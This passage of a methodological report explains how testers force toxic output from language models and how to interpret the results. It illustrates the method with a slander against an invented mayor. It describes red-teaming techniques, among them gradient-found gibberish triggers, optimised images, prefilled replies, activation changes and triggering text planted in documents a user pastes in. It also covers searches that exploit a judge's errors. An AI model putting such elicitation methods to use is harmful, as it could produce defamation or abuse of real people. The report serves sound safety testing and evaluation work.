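# Forcing toxic outputs from language models to test for rare behaviours: methods, findings and limits

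## What a forced-output test is and which questions it can answer

A forced-output test is a safety test of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tester chooses a kind of harmful text, then searches for inputs or alters how the model generates its reply until the model produces such text. This report covers toxic text, which insults, demeans, threatens or defames a person or group, called the target. Chatbots rarely write toxic text in normal use, and the tester wants to know how hard it is to make one do so.

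Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot, the tested model, has produced a toxic reply about Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor of an invented town. The reply calls her a parasite and states as fact that she stole money from a children's hospital, although she stole nothing. How worried the chatbot's developer or Varnholt should be depends on how the reply came about. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a language model produces replies.

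### How a model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, put the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

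A language model calculates token probabilities using exponentials, which are always greater than zero, so every token has some probability of coming next, however small, according to *Sparse Text Generation* (2020). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Suppose a reply about Varnholt has reached her record in office. The model gives probability 0.0001 to a token that opens an accusation, then 0.1 to making it theft from the hospital, then 0.1 to adding the insult. The product is one in a million, mostly because the token that opens the accusation is so unlikely.

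A decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so replies vary. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Two common variants of sampling exclude less likely tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps only the top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out that greedy decoding is the extreme case of this exclusion, since it keeps only one token.

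If the token that opens the accusation falls outside the sampling cutoff, the tested model cannot accuse Varnholt in reply to that prompt, but it can if the tester changes one setting. Two testers who disagree about whether a model "can" write something may just have used different decoding settings.

### Why safety training leaves a small probability behind

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, a good deal of it abusive. In post-training the developer shifts the model towards good replies and away from harmful ones. A common method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores replies with a reward and adjusts the model to earn more of it. The usual recipe also charges a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. The measure of drift is the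 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive what this training would produce if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability the pretrained model gives to text $x$, $r(x)$ is the text's reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each text's pretrained probability by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, which is above zero for any finite reward. Suppose the pretrained model would accuse Varnholt once in a thousand replies, and the accusation's reward is $7\beta$ below that of a normal reply. The accusation's multiplier is then $\exp(-7)$, or about 0.0009, relative to that of a normal reply,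 so its probability falls to roughly one in a million.

Korbak and colleagues contrast training with a KL penalty to a strict ban on curse words, which would set the probability of every text containing one to zero and leave the relative probabilities of other texts unchanged. A filter that discards each offending reply and samples again has the same effect, at least for the offences it recognises. Training with a KL penalty does not reduce the probability of any text to exactly zero.

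Real training only approximates the formula, so the formula gives a reason to expect a residue but not its size in any particular chatbot. Some evidence from inside models also suggests a residue. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which another post-training method, direct preference optimisation, left the internal components linked to toxic text in place and added offsets that route around them.

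The residue also shows up when testers repeat the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of that rise may be false alarms, because the judge (here, a classifier that decides whether a reply is harmful) also has 10,000 chances per request to be wrong.

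Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment for *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sending 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. Their language-model judge had found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it found at least one success for half the requests. One person also read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training gives "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", but they offer this only as a hypothesis because heavy sampling also produces incoherent text that can fool a judge. The human check makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the judge's errors, though it relied on one person's judgement. Both experiments tested requests for harmful help on fairly small models, and neither measured how often a model would slander a mayor.

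### Asked for, forced or unprompted

Varnholt's accusation might appear on someone's screen in any of three situations.

A model may produce the false story about Mayor Varnholt and the hospital theft in three situations. First, a user may ask for it, for example with "write something vicious and false about the mayor". If the model complies, the developer has a misuse problem, but the user knows the story is made up. Second, a tester may force it by attaching a strange string of characters to the prompt, writing the first words of the reply for the model to continue, or changing the model's internal activations. Third, the model may include it without being asked, for example when a pupil asks for three paragraphs on Varnholt for a school project. This case is the worst for Varnholt because the pupil has no reason to doubt the story.

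A model's behaviour in one of these situations is a poor guide to its behaviour in the others. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked a model that accepts both text and images for a vile letter to a neighbour. The model wrote a stiff note of disapproval, but when they added an image optimised for the purpose, it wrote obscene abuse. A tester who saw only one of these letters would have judged the model either polite or vicious.

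There is also a mixed case, which Carlini and colleagues describe as an attack by a malicious third party. An honest user pastes in a document or an email in which somebody else has planted the triggering text. The abuse seems unprovoked to the user, but the person who planted the text forced it.

### Why testers force outputs at all

Counting toxic replies to ordinary questions is a simpler test, but it can miss rare behaviours because test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). ChatGPT's consumer plans alone handled 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year before (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). The total has very likely grown since, as OpenAI reported more than a billion active users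 in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026) and says people use the service more often over time (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026).

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each reply, a test of 1,000 prompts, with one reply to each, has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. At the same rate across all of those 2,627 million daily messages, the behaviour would occur about 2,600 times a day.

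When a toxic output targets a named person, only questions that could lead to her count towards how often it will appear. If 2,000 people a day ask about Varnholt and the model accuses her in one of every million answers, an accusation will appear about once every 500 days. Far more questions could trigger toxic output about a large group, or about anyone whose name comes up.

In a forced-output test, the tester makes the model produce the rare behaviour rather than waiting for it, and records what it took. A developer can then examine the reply, try a fix and repeat the attack. Jones and colleagues instead use a small test set to forecast what will happen across far more queries. Their method also starts from the observation that prompts which look safe often have a small but non-zero chance of producing the behaviour.

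### From universal triggers to worst-case inputs

The practice grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network fail. Most early attacks worked on a single input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that would work on any input. They called these universal adversarial triggers and found them by repeatedly swapping tokens, using the model's gradients to choose each swap.

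One of their models was GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator without safety training. To find a trigger for racist text, they needed only about thirty racist statements, which they wrote themselves, as examples of what the model should be likely to produce. The search returned six tokens of near-gibberish that included the name of a racial group. Of 100 texts that GPT-2 generated from the trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The group's name alone produced such statements only 2% of the time, so it does not explain the trigger's effect by itself. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 about three times the size, which had not been used in the search.

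Wallace and colleagues wanted to expose a security hole, since anyone can copy and share a trigger that works on any input. They also wanted to learn about the model's general habits, reasoning that a trigger that works regardless of context must exploit something global. This worked fairly well for their question-answering models, where some triggers contained words that commonly appear next to answers. They called the GPT-2 triggers "nonsensical" and left open why those worked.

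By 2023 developers were training models specifically to avoid toxic text, and Carlini and colleagues asked whether the training held up in the worst case. They set aside who might attack and why, and focused on "finding any valid input that achieves our attack goal". Their goal was to make the model produce toxic words, because a program can check for these at least approximately, whereas judging whether instructions for a crime would work is much harder. They counted an input $X$ as harmful if $\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X))$ was true, where Gen is the model and isToxic looks for listed words in its output. For models that sample at random they proposed a threshold, $\Pr[\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X))] > \varepsilon$, but they ran their experiments at temperature 0, so they didn't need it.

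Carlini and colleagues used optimised images to make every image-reading model they tried produce the chosen toxic words, in 100% of attempts. Text attacks did badly. The best of them succeeded 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger text attacks would do better.

### Four claims that one toxic reply might support

Back to the tester with the reply about Varnholt. Someone who reads the report could take it to support any of these:

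1. **Reachability.** Some permitted input makes the tested model produce the accusation.
2. **Cost.** A search with a stated budget of attempts, samples or optimisation steps finds such an input.
3. **Elicitation probability.** One given prompt, sampled once, produces the accusation with a stated probability.
4. **Exposure.** People who are not trying to make the model misbehave meet the accusation at a stated rate.

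Reachability is the weakest of these, and under unrestricted random sampling it tells us almost nothing. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every text is reachable in principle, including the accusation against Varnholt. The threshold $\varepsilon$ matters for this reason. The word "permitted" also matters, because a tester who types out the accusation and asks the model to repeat it has reached it too, but has learned very little.

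A search can fail to find an output that the model can produce. If only one string in a million produces the accusation, a tester who stops after 500 will probably miss it. Carlini and colleagues showed that existing attacks fail in this way. They used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2 for which a working input was known to exist, with rare tokens rather than toxic text as the target outputs. The better of the two attacks they tried solved 11.1% of the cases, and only 30.6% even when it could use ten times as many tokens. So when a tester reports that no attack got the model to slander Varnholt, the finding covers only those attacks, with the amount of search the tester allowed.

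Nor does a successful search mean that the prompt usually works. Nguyen and colleagues give the arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 90$ this comes to about 60%. A tester who sends one prompt 90 times will therefore more likely than not end up with a screenshot of the mayor accused of theft. Ninety-nine out of a hundred people who copy the prompt and send it once will get something harmless. (The formula does not cover searches that rewrite the prompt after each failure, since $p$ then changes along the way.)

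A high elicitation probability, in turn, is compatible with no exposure at all. Exposure depends on the query distribution, meaning how often people send each possible prompt:

$$\text{exposure rate} = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of ordinary queries that are prompt $x$, and $p(x)$ is that prompt's elicitation probability. GPT-2's trigger had a $p$ of about 0.63. Its $D$ was as good as zero, because nobody types six tokens of gibberish by accident. If a similar string makes the tested model slander Varnholt two times in three, the pupil with the school project is no worse off, unless someone plants the string in a page that the pupil pastes in.

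Users can also face a real risk when no single prompt looks dangerous. Suppose Varnholt is in the national news and a million people a day ask harmless questions about her, each with a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the accusation that she robbed a children's hospital. Angell and colleagues use the same figures to make the general point. On average, one person a day reads the accusation, and the chance that at least one person reads it on a given day is about 63%. A tester who tried any one of those questions a thousand times would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

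## Choosing the target, defining toxicity and scoring the output

Before sending any prompts, a tester must decide who the toxic text should be about, what text will count as a success, what to compare the result with, and who or what will judge the replies. Mistakes in these choices are hard to fix later. More searching does not make up for a missing comparison or a judge that cannot recognise the text being sought.

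### A person, a group or the user

The target may be a named person, a group, or the user. If a model accuses a named mayor of something, a tester can check the claim against her record, and the claim could make her lose an election. Toxic text about a group is more often a stereotype or an insult, which a tester can't check in the same way, and it affects many people who never took part in the conversation. Abuse of the user doesn't depend on a name, so it could appear in any conversation, and the person it hurts is certain to read it.

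The target also determines what the tested model can draw on. Its training text contains plenty about Muslims or Mexicans but nothing about Varnholt, the invented mayor. If the model accuses her of theft, it has made the story up, presumably from text about other mayors. With a real politician, the model might instead repeat a rumour from its training text or mix up two people with the same name. A test on an invented mayor cannot detect either problem.

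### One exact sentence or any text of a kind

The goal can be an exact string, such as "Ilse Varnholt stole money from the children's hospital", or any text with a stated property, such as accusing her of a crime. A program can check for an exact string by comparing characters, so the judge makes almost no errors. But it will reject a reply that accuses her of robbing sick children, because the words differ. The probability that prompt $x$ produces some reply in the set $T$ of all replies with the property is

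$$P(T \mid x) = \sum_{y \in T} p(y \mid x)$$

and an exact string is only one $y$ in that sum. If the model could word the accusation in a thousand ways, each with a probability of one in a billion, it would accuse her once in a million replies. A test for one wording would put the figure a thousand times too low.

Using an exact string as the target also means that the tester writes the slander. Success then shows that the search can steer the model to a given sentence, but it is little evidence of what the model would produce by itself. If the target is a property of the output instead, the model generates the content, but the tester needs a judge that can recognise the property.

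Either way, the tester should write down the goal before searching. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, note that most work on automated red teaming (using a program to attack a model and expose its faults) does not do this, so readers have to infer the goal from how the researchers judged success. Padmakumar and colleagues also warn that an attacking model trained on the verdicts of a general safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even though the classifier covers much more. If the goal was a false accusation against Varnholt, a reply that only swears at her should not count.

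### Matched targets, harmless goals and equal budgets

If the search gets the tested model to call Varnholt a thief after 400 attempts, that is not yet evidence of bias against her or against women in office, because the same search might work on anybody. The tester needs to compare matched targets by using the same prompts with only the name changed, for example to that of an equally unknown male mayor of a similar town whose name takes up about as many tokens.

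In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models' refusals depend on the group being targeted. They took 800 requests for demeaning text and inserted the name of each of 41 groups, which made 32,800 prompts. Among religious groups, all three models they tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, each since superseded) refused most often for Jews or Muslims and least often for Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were near the bottom. A tester who tried only Taoists would therefore have thought these models far more compliant than one who tried only Jews. However, GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders, and the researchers ran everything only once.

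A prompt can contain more than one identity, and then the tester has to hold the others still. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes in which a member of one group mocks another, then swapped the two. Their measure is the gap between the two refusal rates:

$$\text{ARR} = |RR(A \to B) - RR(B \to A)|$$

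The gap between a wealthy speaker mocking the poor and a poor speaker mocking the wealthy was 67.5 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.8 for Grok 4. The study also included requests that named only the target, to measure the effect of naming a speaker. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average. So if one prompt about Varnholt comes from "her opponent" and the matching prompt about a male mayor comes from "a journalist", the difference in speakers spoils the comparison.

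*The Safety Divide*, a well-publicised study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models, which anyone can download and run. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each, including antisemitic tropes, Holocaust denial and requests for dangerous information. The prompt for Holocaust denial drew harmful content 14% of the time. ADL compared the models with one another and with two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but describes no matching prompts about other groups. Its results are therefore evidence about which models comply with antisemitic requests, but they cannot show whether the models treat Jews worse than Catholics or Sikhs. Khorramrouz and Levy's results suggest that the reverse may hold for some models. ADL calls the study exploratory and says it did not report settings such as temperature.

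Matched targets do not show how much of the result is due to the attack, so the tester also needs a harmless target of equal length, such as the claim that Varnholt planted lime trees beside the hospital. If the search produces this claim and the accusation of theft with equal effort, it can probably make the model write almost anything, and the slander is evidence of the search's power. If the harmless claim takes 50 attempts and the accusation takes 5,000, something in the model makes the accusation in particular harder to produce. The harmless claim should also be false, and about as unlikely an output as the accusation would be without safety training. Otherwise the comparison mixes the model's resistance to slander with its tendency to avoid inventing facts.

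The search budget must be the same for every target and goal. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success whichever mayor the prompt names. With 90 attempts on Varnholt and 10 on her male counterpart, the tester has about a 60% chance of getting an output that slanders her and about a 10% chance of getting one that slanders him, a difference that a reader could easily mistake for sexism in the model.

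In an early study, *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) let the models pick the targets. They started with a sentence calling some group nice or not nice, and asked Google's PaLM 2 to make it more toxic, allowing it to add other groups. They fed each answer back with the same request until PaLM 2's safety filter was triggered or the text repeated itself. The 1,266 groups, two opening sentences and 30 combinations of settings gave 75,960 runs, of which 70,477 produced at least one toxic rewrite. PaLM 2 often added women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people, none of whom were among the starting groups. Several other models behaved similarly, although GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted.

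Leaving the choice of target open can bring up groups that the tester would not have thought of, but it gives weaker evidence of how hostile a model is to each group. Each step rewrites the last one, so a group tends to stay once it has entered the text, and some groups come up more often in any writing about society. A tester repeating the design could run a control that asks for kinder text under the same rules, to see which groups appear there. The filter blocked 23.8% of first requests about religions but only 5.41% of those about ethnic groups. This comparison is properly matched, though it reflects the filter more than the model behind it. Google strengthened its safeguards after Dutta and colleagues reported the problem, so these figures are out of date.

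### What counts as toxic

For most of the past decade, researchers took their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found problems with this definition. Toxic posts often draw people into a discussion instead of making them leave. The definition also requires both rudeness and this effect on readers, but the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for either one alone.

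The definition also fits slander poorly. "According to the town's auditors, Mayor Varnholt moved hospital funds into a private account" is polite but would do her more harm than the word "parasite". Hartmann and colleagues describe similar mismatches in published research. For instance, Perspective's scores agreed badly with human ratings of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, with an F1 score of 0.33 at best, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

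A tester therefore needs a written criterion for the harm. For Varnholt, it might count any reply that falsely states that she committed a crime, or that insults her in the model's own voice. It would exclude a reply that mentions the accusation only to deny it, or that repeats the user's insult but declines to join in. Two people can apply a draft of the criterion to the same fifty replies and rewrite it wherever they disagree. They should do this before the search starts, because afterwards it is tempting to stretch the criterion to fit what the search found.

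### Word lists, classifiers, language models and people

A word list is the simplest way to score toxicity. It is fast, its results are repeatable, and anyone can inspect it. But text can be toxic without containing any listed word. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, stopped GPT-2 from generating any word on a list of slurs and swearwords. On prompts that were not themselves toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, as scored by Perspective, fell only from 48% to 43%.

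Word lists also flag harmless replies. ADL scanned for terms such as "racist" and "bomb", so a reply explaining why a claim is racist could count as harmful, though people reviewed some of the replies for ADL. GPT-5 got a safety score of 0.75, while the older GPT-4o got 0.94. ADL suggests this is partly because GPT-5 tends to discuss hateful ideas where GPT-4o refused. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 0.99, partly by refusing nearly everything.

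Perspective is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, and it can recognise some abuse that contains no listed words. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. But its errors are uneven. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that it over-flagged African-American English and harmless mentions of being gay, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If the accusation of hospital theft appears only in the last of a pupil's three paragraphs on Varnholt, Perspective does not score it.

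Its scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published. The number of prompts above the toxicity threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. They also rescored old outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place, with first place being the least toxic. They advise rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time and recording the date.

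That advice will soon no longer apply to Perspective. In early December 2026 the service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers will be able to use these for historical comparisons, but not to score new replies.

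No single tool replaces it. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models that apply a policy written by the user, are more flexible, but their results depend on the policy's wording. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a fixed version of an open classifier that the tester has checked against known cases. For a test about Varnholt, a model such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, with the written criterion as its policy, is probably the best automatic option, provided the tester publishes the policy and model version with the result.

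General-purpose language models can also act as judges. They can read the whole conversation and apply a long criterion, but each has its own habits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate social media comments that people had already rated for hatefulness on ten questions. To separate the comment from the rater they used a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing:

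$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = H - Q - R - A_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater answering a question about a comment picks answer $k$ rather than the next milder one. It depends on how hateful the comment is ($H$), how hateful a comment must be to score high on that question ($Q$), how reluctant the rater is to give high scores ($R$) and how large the step up to that answer is ($A_k$). Without such a statistical model, a tester can wrongly conclude that a language model is well behaved when the judge is just lenient.

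The language models ranked the comments in much the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.92), but a comment had to be more severe before they called it dehumanising, violent or genocidal. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to require a more severe comment before calling it hateful. A developer who upgrades the judge might therefore see measured toxicity fall with no change in the tested model. Agreement between language models does not show that their scores are valid either. They agreed well on the question about violence, but a stronger answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

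Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models' ratings shifted with the group a comment was about, in ways that differed from the human ratings. Matched prompts do not remove this problem. Suppose 5% of replies about each of two groups are toxic, and the judge flags all of them but also flags 1% of the clean replies about one group and 4% of those about the other. The tester will report toxicity rates of about 6% and 9%, a gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

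A judge's accuracy can vary between categories of reply. Khorramrouz and Levy used keywords and then language models to sort replies into refusals, partial refusals and full compliance, and two people checked 500 of them. The automatic judge had an F1 score of 98% for refusals but only 54% for full compliance, which it often mistook for partial refusal. Their finding that refusal rates differ between groups is therefore much more reliable than any finding about how often a model complied without a disclaimer.

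Testers still check the other judges against human judgement, but people disagree too, sometimes because they know different things. A reader from Varnholt's town might notice a reply echoing an old smear that an outsider would miss. People are also slow, and reading abuse all day can harm them.

### The two RealToxicityPrompts scores

Once the judge has scored each reply, the tester has to combine the scores. The usual way comes from Gehman and colleagues, who cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half, used the first halves as prompts, and had each model continue every prompt 25 times. They reported two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these over the prompts. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a later version of the test in 17 languages, give it as a formula, which with $K$ continuations $c_1, \dots,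 c_K$ of each prompt in the set $\mathcal{P}$ and a judge $t$ amounts to

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{i \le K} t(c_i)$$

The second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-3, which had no safety training, scored 0.52 on the first measure and 50% on the second with non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 87% with toxic prompts.

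Both numbers describe a model's worst reply in a batch, so they rise as the batch grows. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and about 0.65 over 100. If 24 replies about Varnholt score 0.05 and one scores 0.95, the maximum is 0.95 and the prompt counts as toxic, even though the average is under 0.09. The maximum is useful for checking whether a bad reply is possible, and the average for estimating what a typical user gets.

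Ranking models by average toxicity instead of toxicity probability can reverse their order. Jain and colleagues found that, among six multilingual models, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity but the lowest toxicity probability in the languages with the most training text. They also suspect that one small model scored low on toxicity because its replies were short and of poor quality. Its replies averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Very short replies leave little room for toxic content, so testers should report reply length alongside toxicity.

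### When most alarms are false

Judges that work well on balanced examples can fail when toxic replies are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 about Varnholt is toxic, and the judge catches every toxic reply but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A million replies contain 100 toxic ones and 999,900 clean ones, so the judge flags 100 replies correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A tester who reports the flagged share as the rate of toxic replies will put it at about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

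| Clean replies wrongly flagged | False alarms per million replies | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

In principle the tester can correct for this. If $b$ is the true share of toxic replies, $s$ the share of toxic replies that the judge catches and $f$ the share of clean replies that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is $q = bs + (1-b)f$, and so

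$$b = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

The correction is unreliable when $b$ is much smaller than $f$. If the tester believes that $f$ is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the formula gives 11 toxic replies in 10,000 when the true number is one. Hand-checking 10,000 clean replies would still leave an uncertainty in $f$ of about a tenth of a percentage point, as large as the error in this example.

The same arithmetic affects how to read a score. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's output as a probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw set the scale using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one there, then among replies of which one in 10,000 is toxic the odds are 9 to 9,999, or roughly one in 1,100. (This assumes that the tested model's replies otherwise resemble the comments Jigsaw used, which is doubtful.)

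A better remedy is to check the flagged replies with a second judge. If that judge also flags 1% of clean replies, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, it will cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. A person can then read the 200 or so replies that both flag. But the mistakes of two judges are usually related. Perspective and Detoxify were trained on related data, and if the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, 5,000 false alarms remain. Pairing judges that work differently, such as a classifier and a language model given the written criterion, helps reduce this overlap.

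Toxic replies that the judge misses are harder to find. If it misses 10 of the 100 toxic replies, those 10 are among some 990,000 unflagged ones, and a person who reads 1,000 of the unflagged replies has about a 1% chance of finding any. The tester can instead add toxic replies written for the purpose, including politely worded ones, and count how many the judge flags.

### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

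Ordinary sampling picks up the judge's errors at the rate they occur. A search picks up more of them, because it keeps whatever the judge scores highest. The score can be treated as the reply's real toxicity plus an error. The highest-scoring of many candidates will have high toxicity, a large error, or both, and when real toxicity is rare, the cause will usually be the error. In the Varnholt example, 10,000 candidates would contain one slander and about 100 clean replies that the judge wrongly flags, so a search that stops at the first flag would stop at a clean reply about 99% of the time. A search that learns from the scores makes the problem worse, because once it finds a phrase that the judge wrongly scores as toxic, it produces more replies like it.

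Hartmann and colleagues describe this problem across a whole field. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, trained models on them, and then graded the models with Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's errors scored well because Perspective made the same errors when grading it.

Testers can avoid this problem by keeping at least one judge out of the search. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacking model on a language model's verdicts, then tested it on new goals with detectors that had played no part in the training. For a test about Varnholt, people should also read every reply that the search counts as a success, or a random sample if there are too many, without knowing which method or model version produced it. The tester can then report how many successes passed each check. If the search's own judge accepted 40 replies and two readers agreed that nine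 of them were successes, the result is nine.

If possible, readers should also not know which target a reply concerns. This is easy when the targets are two mayors, because a placeholder can replace the name. Hiding the target often fails for groups, because a phrase may be harmless about one group and an old slur about another.

### Testers who belong to the target group

This is one reason to involve people from the group itself. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on as less able. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful stereotypes about their own group. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

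The participants noticed harms that a word list would miss. Their most frequent objection, marked 35 times, was that a reply took the inferiority of regional universities for granted. Many also objected when a chatbot presented discrimination as a fact of life for graduates to overcome by themselves. The 52 successes are a weak measure of bias because, as with the weakness already described, nobody tried the same prompts about graduates of Seoul universities. The participants also judged their own attacks, after the researchers had asked them to aim for harmful replies. The study is more useful for the kinds of harm they identified, and for what it found out about the testers, than as a measure of bias.

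Kim and colleagues gave the participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, with effect sizes of about 1 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). Participants became more conscious of stigma and had a lower opinion of their group, though their individual self-esteem stayed about the same. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or accepting the chatbot's statements about them. One participant said it felt as if the whole world was speaking, because the chatbot had learned from everyone.

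Most nevertheless viewed the work positively and wanted to do it again, and 14 of them said that 45 minutes was too short. They said they were proud of their skill, had become better at spotting bias in chatbots and felt they were protecting others like them. They reported these benefits in interviews right after the session, and there was no follow-up. Without a control group, it is also impossible to tell how much of the distress came from being the target and how much from reading abuse for 45 minutes.

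Kim and colleagues took considerable precautions for such a short task. They warned applicants about the content and turned away seven whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time on full pay. Participants then did a breathing exercise, had a debriefing and were offered free counselling. The researchers did not test which of these measures helped. They suggest counting a safe reply as an achievement, because some participants felt relieved when their attacks failed, although they had been told this was a failure. A company whose staff read toxic replies every week has reason to do at least as much, because the effects of long exposure could well be worse.

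### Real people named in a test

The targets of toxic text usually have no say in a test. Varnholt is invented so that no real person is falsely accused of theft, and testers should use an invented target by default. They should also check that no real person shares the target's name and office. Some tests need a real name, such as those that check whether a model repeats a rumour from its training text. A public figure is then a better choice than a private person, who has fewer means of answering a false story.

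Testers should handle the outputs as carefully as they choose the name. A slander published in an appendix can reach search engines, and perhaps the training data of later models, without the explanation that came with it. Testers can instead publish counts and paraphrases, and keep the full text where only reviewers can see it. Dutta and colleagues blacked out the names of the targeted groups in the main part of their paper, and Hartmann and colleagues released scores and record numbers without the abusive texts. If harmless questions about a real person produce the accusation, the developer needs the exact prompts to fix the problem. The person also has a strong claim to know, and the tester should be ready to tell them how often it happens.

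## Searching for an input that produces the toxic output

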